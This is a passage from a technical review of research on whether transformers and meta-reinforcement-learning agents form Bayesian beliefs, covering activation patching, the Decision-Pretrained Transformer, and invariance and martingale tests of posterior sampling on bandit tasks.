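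Researchers could instead compare the ideal belief with the residual stream at the last position. A close match in both directions would show that this vector is a compact summary. Researchers could even predict each summary from the previous one and the new token, because ideal beliefs have this property. But the network might still compute every summary from the full list of tokens. A match between states is therefore not evidence of updating here, although it would be if the network had only its states to work from.

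Implanting a state, as Mikulik and colleagues did with LSTMs, can separate the two possibilities. The closest equivalent for transformers is *activation patching*, in which researchers record activity during one run, insert it at chosen layers and positions in another, and observe how the output changes. The choice of positions matters because any activity they don't replace can still influence later steps.

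The coin task shows how such a test could work. A transformer that has learned the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 4/5 after HHH and 2/5 after TTH. Suppose researchers replace all of the network's activity at the third position of HHH, including the keys and values, with its activity at the third position of TTH. The third token is H in both sequences, so the replacement doesn't change the tokens themselves. The prediction at that position changes to 2/5, but this is uninformative because the output comes directly from the replaced activity. The informative prediction comes after another head. A network that updates the belief at the third position should then predict 1/2, because the implanted counts of one head and two tails become two of each. A network that rereads the tokens counts four heads and should predict 5/6. A prediction between these values would suggest a mixture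 of the two methods.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) instead infers the network's prior and posterior from its outputs, without using its internal activity.

### From predictors to agents that act

All the transformers above were passive predictors, whose outputs did not affect their later inputs. An agent trained on reward may keep less than the full belief, so results from predictors may not hold for agents.

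In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. They trained a transformer on agents in a grid world and a recurrent network on a simulated four-legged robot. The training data consisted of observations and actions, with no rewards and no labels showing which location an expert was heading for.

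Linear decoders could read the expert's current subgoal from the transformer's residual stream. As the expert moved and its destination became clearer, the decoders put more probability on the correct subgoal. Accuracy rose until about the fourth of six layers and stayed high in the remaining layers. This resembles a belief that sharpens with evidence, but the researchers compared the decoders' output with the true subgoal, not with an ideal observer's posterior, so they did not test whether the amount of uncertainty was correct.

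They also intervened. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U and used it to change the residual stream e at one layer:

e ← e + U e

When the researchers switched on the matrices in the right order, the networks completed longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training. The intervention worked best near the middle of the network, although decoding worked just as well near the end. Changing the subgoal in the last layers probably comes too late to change the action. The experiment shows that the network's activity can be steered towards a subgoal. It is weaker evidence that the network's own belief works the same way, because the researchers trained each matrix to produce the desired actions rather than copying a state the network had formed by itself.

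Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a transformer that learns a new task from experience with its weights frozen. It received a record of another agent's exploration of a maze, followed by its own current location, and had to choose the best action. In a 5 × 5 grid, it usually reached near-maximal return when the record included just one encounter with the reward. It often took shortcuts through places that did not appear in the record. Unlike an RL² agent, the transformer was trained on correct actions rather than reward and did not choose how to explore.

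Their analysis showed that the transformer computed intermediate results while reading the record of its experiences, stored them at the positions of the individual memories, and retrieved them when it had to act. A decoder that reads beliefs from only the last position would miss this part of the state.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have decoded an ideal observer's belief from a transformer trained by meta-RL. Some meta-RL transformers have a belief built in. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution, samples a "belief" from it, and uses that to predict rewards and next states, much as VariBAD does. Finding a belief in that layer reveals little about what a transformer would learn from reward alone. Kuo and colleagues' tiger problems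 and changing bandits would be natural first tests, since the ideal beliefs are known and the recurrent results are available for comparison.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports decoding the true state of a small environment from a language model's activations. The environment had a key, a door and 39 possible positions for the agent. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a decoder identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time, against 2.6% by chance, and its best guess was within one step of the true position in 95.5% of cases. After the reasoning, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%. The model may have lost track of its position, or it may have started choosing an action while the information remained available at earlier tokens. Decoding from those earlier tokens and altering what they store would help distinguish these explanations.

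## Testing transformer agents for Bayesian behaviour

Some tests for Bayesian behaviour need only an agent's outputs, so they work on any architecture. They check whether the agent's action probabilities satisfy equations that must hold if it is Bayesian. A sound test can show that an agent isn't exactly Bayesian, but passing doesn't reveal how the agent works, since one that rereads its whole history at every step could pass.

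### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from correct answers instead of reward:

1. Draw a task, such as a five-armed bandit.
2. Collect a *context*, which is a list of actions taken in that task and the rewards they brought. The actions can be random.
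3. Label the context with the task's best action, which the researchers know because they created the task.
4. Train the transformer to predict this label from the first pull, the first two pulls, and so on, using the log-loss.

After training, the weights stay frozen. In a new task, DPT starts with an empty context, draws an action from its predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the context.

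DPT's training method is essentially the one Ortega and colleagues gave for a Thompson sampler, so in theory DPT is a posterior sampler rather than a Bayes-optimal agent.

Lee and colleagues proved this under two main assumptions. The network must match the training distribution exactly, and the actions in the training contexts must depend only on what the player had observed. When they broke the second assumption by adding an expert's actions to the training contexts, DPT learned a different strategy, which avoided arms with little data. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of training a transformer to imitate an expert algorithm.

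On five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB. In a dark 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal, it reached a higher final return than RL². But DPT was trained with the optimal actions, which RL² never receives.

### Same evidence, same action probabilities

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether DPT really behaves as the theory predicts. They count an agent as a posterior sampler if its probability of taking action a after context D has the form

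π(a | D) = Σ_θ K(a | θ) P(θ | D)

where K is a fixed rule for choosing actions when the task θ is known. For Thompson sampling, K always picks the best arm. The definition allows any prior, so an agent can't fail merely because its prior differs from the training distribution.

One consequence is *sufficient-statistic invariance*. In a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the posterior depends only on the number of successes and failures on each arm. Since K is fixed, two contexts with the same counts must give the same action probabilities.

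Suppose a two-armed bandit has uniform priors, and the context contains a success and a failure on the left arm and a failure on the right arm. The left arm is then better with posterior probability 0.7, so a Thompson sampler must choose it with probability 0.7 after any of the six possible orders of these results. A network that chooses left with probability 0.7 after one order and 0.75 after another is not a Thompson sampler.

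### No expected change from imagined evidence

The other consequence is the *martingale property*. Suppose an agent continues the context with pulls it has made up, drawing both the actions and the rewards from its own predictions. It has learned nothing new about the task, so its action probabilities should not change on average:

E[ π(a | D and m imagined pulls) ] = π(a | D)

This follows from the definition of π(a | D) as the expected value of K(a | θ) given D, because the average of all possible later expectations, weighted by probability, equals the present expectation.

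For example, after one success on the left arm and nothing else, a Thompson sampler chooses left with probability 2/3. There are four possibilities for the next pull:

| Imagined pull | Probability | Later probability of choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| left, reward | 4/9 | 3/4 |
| left, no reward | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| right, reward | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| right, no reward | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The weighted average of the last column is 2/3, as required.

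In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test language models. In their example, a model fills in the results of patients not yet treated in a drug trial. If its prediction for the next patient changes on average after it has imagined the others' results, the model has treated its own predictions as new evidence, which they call an "introspective hallucination". They gave models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 50 outcomes of a simulated biased coin. Most of the models passed when they generated another 25 outcomes, but failures were more common when they generated 100.

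### Results on three kinds of bandit

DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next action and reward in the record. All three agents were small transformers with four layers, each 32 units wide.

| | Gaussian bandit | Bernoulli bandit | Linear bandit |
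|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rewards | normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 0 or 1 | normal, standard deviation 0.3 |
| What the agent must learn | five means | five probabilities | two numbers that determine all ten means |
| Training tasks | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Context lengths tested | 50 to 500 | 50 to 500 | 25 to 200 |

For each test of invariance, the researchers drew 5,000 new tasks and changed the contexts without changing the sufficient statistics. They either sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest or, except in the Bernoulli bandit, replaced each arm's rewards with others that had the same average. They compared the average action probabilities before and after the change with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several quantities at once. They ran each test on contexts the agent had collected and on contexts from another source.

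All three agents failed every test of invariance. The p-values ranged from 0.0002 to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

For each martingale test, the researchers fixed one starting context and had the agent simulate 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 pulls. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. The two tests GDPT passed were both on the Bernoulli bandit, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

GDPT failed these tests even though it performed well. On the Gaussian bandit, its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but its action probabilities differed. Chen and colleagues measured the difference by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Regret similar to that of Thompson sampling is therefore not enough to show that an agent is a posterior sampler.

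### Networks that cannot detect order

A transformer normally receives the position of each item in its input. To test whether sensitivity to order caused the failures, Chen and colleagues removed this information from DPT and DPT′ on the Gaussian bandit, let every position attend to every other, and averaged the results. GDPT can't work this way, because it would have access to the pairs it is supposed to predict.

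As intended, sorting no longer had any effect. But both agents still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations.

This conclusion does not hold for the Bernoulli bandit. When rewards are 0 or 1, two contexts with the same counts contain the same pulls, possibly in a different order. Only a difference in order can then break sufficient-statistic invariance, so a network that ignores order satisfies it automatically.

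### What the tests can and cannot detect

Chen and colleagues tabulate only p-values for these tests, which depend on the number of samples as well as the size of the effect. Hotelling's statistic is

T² = N z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ z̄

where N is the number of contexts, z̄ is the average change in the action probabilities (leaving out one arm, since the changes add up to zero), and S is the covariance matrix of the changes. With 5,000 contexts and five arms, an average change of about 4% of a standard deviation is enough to fail. Sorting 50-pull contexts that came from a random policy on the Gaussian bandit gave DPT a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹². This corresponds to an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation was 0.01, that is a change of about 0.003 in probability, but if it was 0.3, the change is about 0.1. The p-value can't distinguish these cases.

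Averaging over tasks also hides most of the effect of order. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, every arm has the same prior. An agent that always chose the arm in the last pair of its context would be extremely sensitive to order, but it would still pass the test. Each of the five arms comes last equally often before and after sorting, so the agent's average probabilities would be 1/5 in both cases. Any agent that treats the arms alike will pass for the same reason. The failures on these bandits are real violations, but they show only that the changes shift the agent's average preference for particular arms. A better measure would be the average total variation distance between an agent's choice probabilities before and after each change.

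The altered contexts are also unlike anything in training. During training, 500 rewards would almost never arrive in ascending order by chance. The replacement rewards vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of up to about 0.58, nearly twice that of the real rewards. An exact posterior sampler would be unaffected, but training does little to make a network treat such contexts correctly. Random reordering would be fairer for contexts from a random policy, but it leaves the distribution of contexts unchanged, so the average difference would be zero for any agent. Chen and colleagues chose sorting and replacement to avoid this problem.

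### Problems with the imagined pulls

A more basic problem with the martingale results is that DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, but a posterior sampler often pulls a worse arm. In the example with one success on the left arm, the best arm gives a reward with probability 3/4, whichever arm it is, but the arm Thompson sampling picks does so with probability only 11/18, or about 0.61. If the imagined rewards have probability 3/4, the expected probability of choosing left falls from 0.667 to 0.653 after one imagined pull. Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would then fail the test, so its failures are not good evidence against posterior sampling.

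GDPT is a better test because it learns from the rewards of the arms the player pulled. However, it predicts the next action and reward together, so if its reward prediction doesn't depend on which arm it has just sampled, the imagined pulls will again follow the wrong distribution.

GDPT's results on the Bernoulli bandit are also less clear than the count of 78 failures suggests. For the 50-pull context that GDPT had collected itself, the five p-values ranged from 0.013 to 0.099. About four of 80 tests at the 5% level should fail by chance, so these five results are weak evidence. Each starting context is also a single example, and the agent might do better or worse on others.

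Long continuations make failure more likely too. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model makes a mistake with probability p at each step, it makes at least one mistake over m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 steps and 99% for 450. They kept their continuations short for this reason.

### Putting a price on violations

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring how much a violation costs. For a network that predicts observations, the cost is the extra log-loss compared with the ideal Bayesian predictor. They separate it into two parts:

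average cost of a single order = cost of the order-averaged prediction + J

The order-averaged prediction is the mean of the network's predictions over all orders considered. J is the extra loss from using just one order, and it is zero only if order has no effect.

Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 0.60, and a network predicts 0.62 after seeing the tosses in one order and 0.58 after seeing them in another. The average prediction equals the ideal, so J is the entire excess loss, about 0.0012 bits per toss. The difference would be easy to detect with a large enough sample, but it hardly affects the quality of the predictions.

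Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on simulated coin tosses. When the transformers had no information about position, changing the order of the tosses had no effect on their predictions beyond rounding error. With positional information, the variance of the predictions across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the predicted probabilities typically differed by 0.001 or less. The average loss was about 0.002 bits per toss higher than a Bayesian predictor's, and between 0.005 and 0.01 higher for the worst order they sampled.

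The effect was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. On a similar prediction task, the standard deviation across orders was about 0.07. Even so, after four examples the model's predictions, averaged across orders, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies.

A bandit player's mistakes should be measured in lost reward rather than log-loss. Moving 1% of the probability from the best arm to one that pays 0.2 less loses 0.002 per pull, or one unit of reward over 500 pulls, and the opposite shift gains the same amount. Thompson sampling isn't optimal, so departing from it can increase reward. GDPT's regret suggests that its violations reduce reward only slightly on the Gaussian bandits in the experiment. They could matter more to anyone using its action probabilities as a measure of uncertainty, or relying on Lee and colleagues' regret guarantees,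 which assume exact posterior sampling.

### Recovering a prior and a posterior from predictions

Aswadi and colleagues use imagined data for a different purpose, which is to find out what a network believes about the task. Their method, *predictive Monte Carlo*, has three steps:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as a series of coin tosses, and let it generate a long continuation from its own predictions.
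2. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the fraction of heads.
3. Repeat this many times. The spread of the estimates approximates the network's posterior, or its prior if the prompt was empty.

Comparing individual predictions can miss differences that this method reveals. A network whose prior puts all its weight on a fair coin and a network with a uniform prior over the coin's bias both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. But long sequences generated by the first network will all contain about 50% heads, while the share in those generated by the second will range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

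Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then prompted it with 32 tosses, 5 of them heads. The recovered posterior closely matched the correct one, a beta distribution with a mean of 0.18. With an empty prompt, the method recovered the uniform prior.

They then trained transformers on a limited number of tasks sampled from a broad distribution. The tasks involved drawing coloured balls from urns, linear regression, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. An ideal Bayesian's prior would contain only the tasks in the training set. With eight regression tasks, the recovered prior matched those eight. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posteriors came closer to those of an observer whose prior was the broad distribution, even though the narrower prior would have given a lower training loss. With 32 tasks, the network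 first approached the broad prior and later moved towards the narrow one. The match between the prior and the training distribution therefore depended on the number of tasks and the length of training, whereas Ortega and colleagues' argument treats the two as the same.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the failures Chen and colleagues reported, because two distributions can match closely and still have small differences that 5,000 samples can detect. The networks also had different tasks, since Aswadi and colleagues' transformers only predicted observations and did not choose actions.

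Chen and colleagues' results matter for the method's validity because the estimates are draws from a posterior only if the network's predictions satisfy the martingale property or a weaker version of it. Aswadi and colleagues did not check this. When the recovered distribution matches a known answer, the match is enough evidence that the method worked. But on regression prompts from outside the training tasks, the recovered distribution matched neither of the two reference posteriors, and the researchers can't tell whether the network's predictions reflected some other belief or the method failed.

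The method may not need an exact martingale. Aswadi and colleagues cite work on TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. TabPFN fails the martingale test, but uncertainty ranges based on the data it generates still contain the true value about as often as they should.

### Would recurrent agents pass?

A recurrent agent's surplus memory is harmless on the training tasks if it never affects the outputs. Chen and colleagues found differences in the outputs, and surplus memory alone can't explain those differences.

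On Mikulik and colleagues' prediction tasks, the agents matched the ideal agent almost perfectly, so their predictions can differ only slightly between two orders of the same observations. Chlon and colleagues proved that the average squared total variation distance between predictions from two orders is at most twice the average KL divergence from the ideal. If the divergence is 0.001 nats at some step, the typical distance between orders is at most about 0.045. This limit can't be calculated for the bandit tasks, because Mikulik and colleagues compared only rewards there. Kuo and colleagues also compared returns rather than action probabilities.

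As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run Chen and colleagues' tests on RL² agents. The closest work is *SplAgger* (2024), which examined whether meta-RL agents benefit from order-sensitive memory. On a planning task, the best policy didn't require such memory, but a recurrent network still learned faster than order-invariant designs. The paper's explanation is that the network can first learn a mediocre strategy that depends on order, then improve on it.

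Researchers could apply the invariance test directly to RL², since a Bayes-optimal agent's choices also need to depend only on the counts, except when two arms are equally good. The agent can then use the order of past results to choose between them without losing any reward.

The martingale test would not work on RL²'s actions, because a Bayes-optimal agent should fail it. Such an agent explores early and exploits later. In the earlier two-pull game, the optimal player always starts with the unknown arm, then switches to the known arm half the time, so its probability of choosing the unknown arm falls from 1 to an average of 1/2.

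An agent's predictions of reward are a better target for the test. In a bandit that doesn't change, the predicted reward probability of each arm should stay the same on average as the agent simulates more pulls. RL² doesn't predict reward, but Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent has a decoder that does, so it could generate its own continuations.
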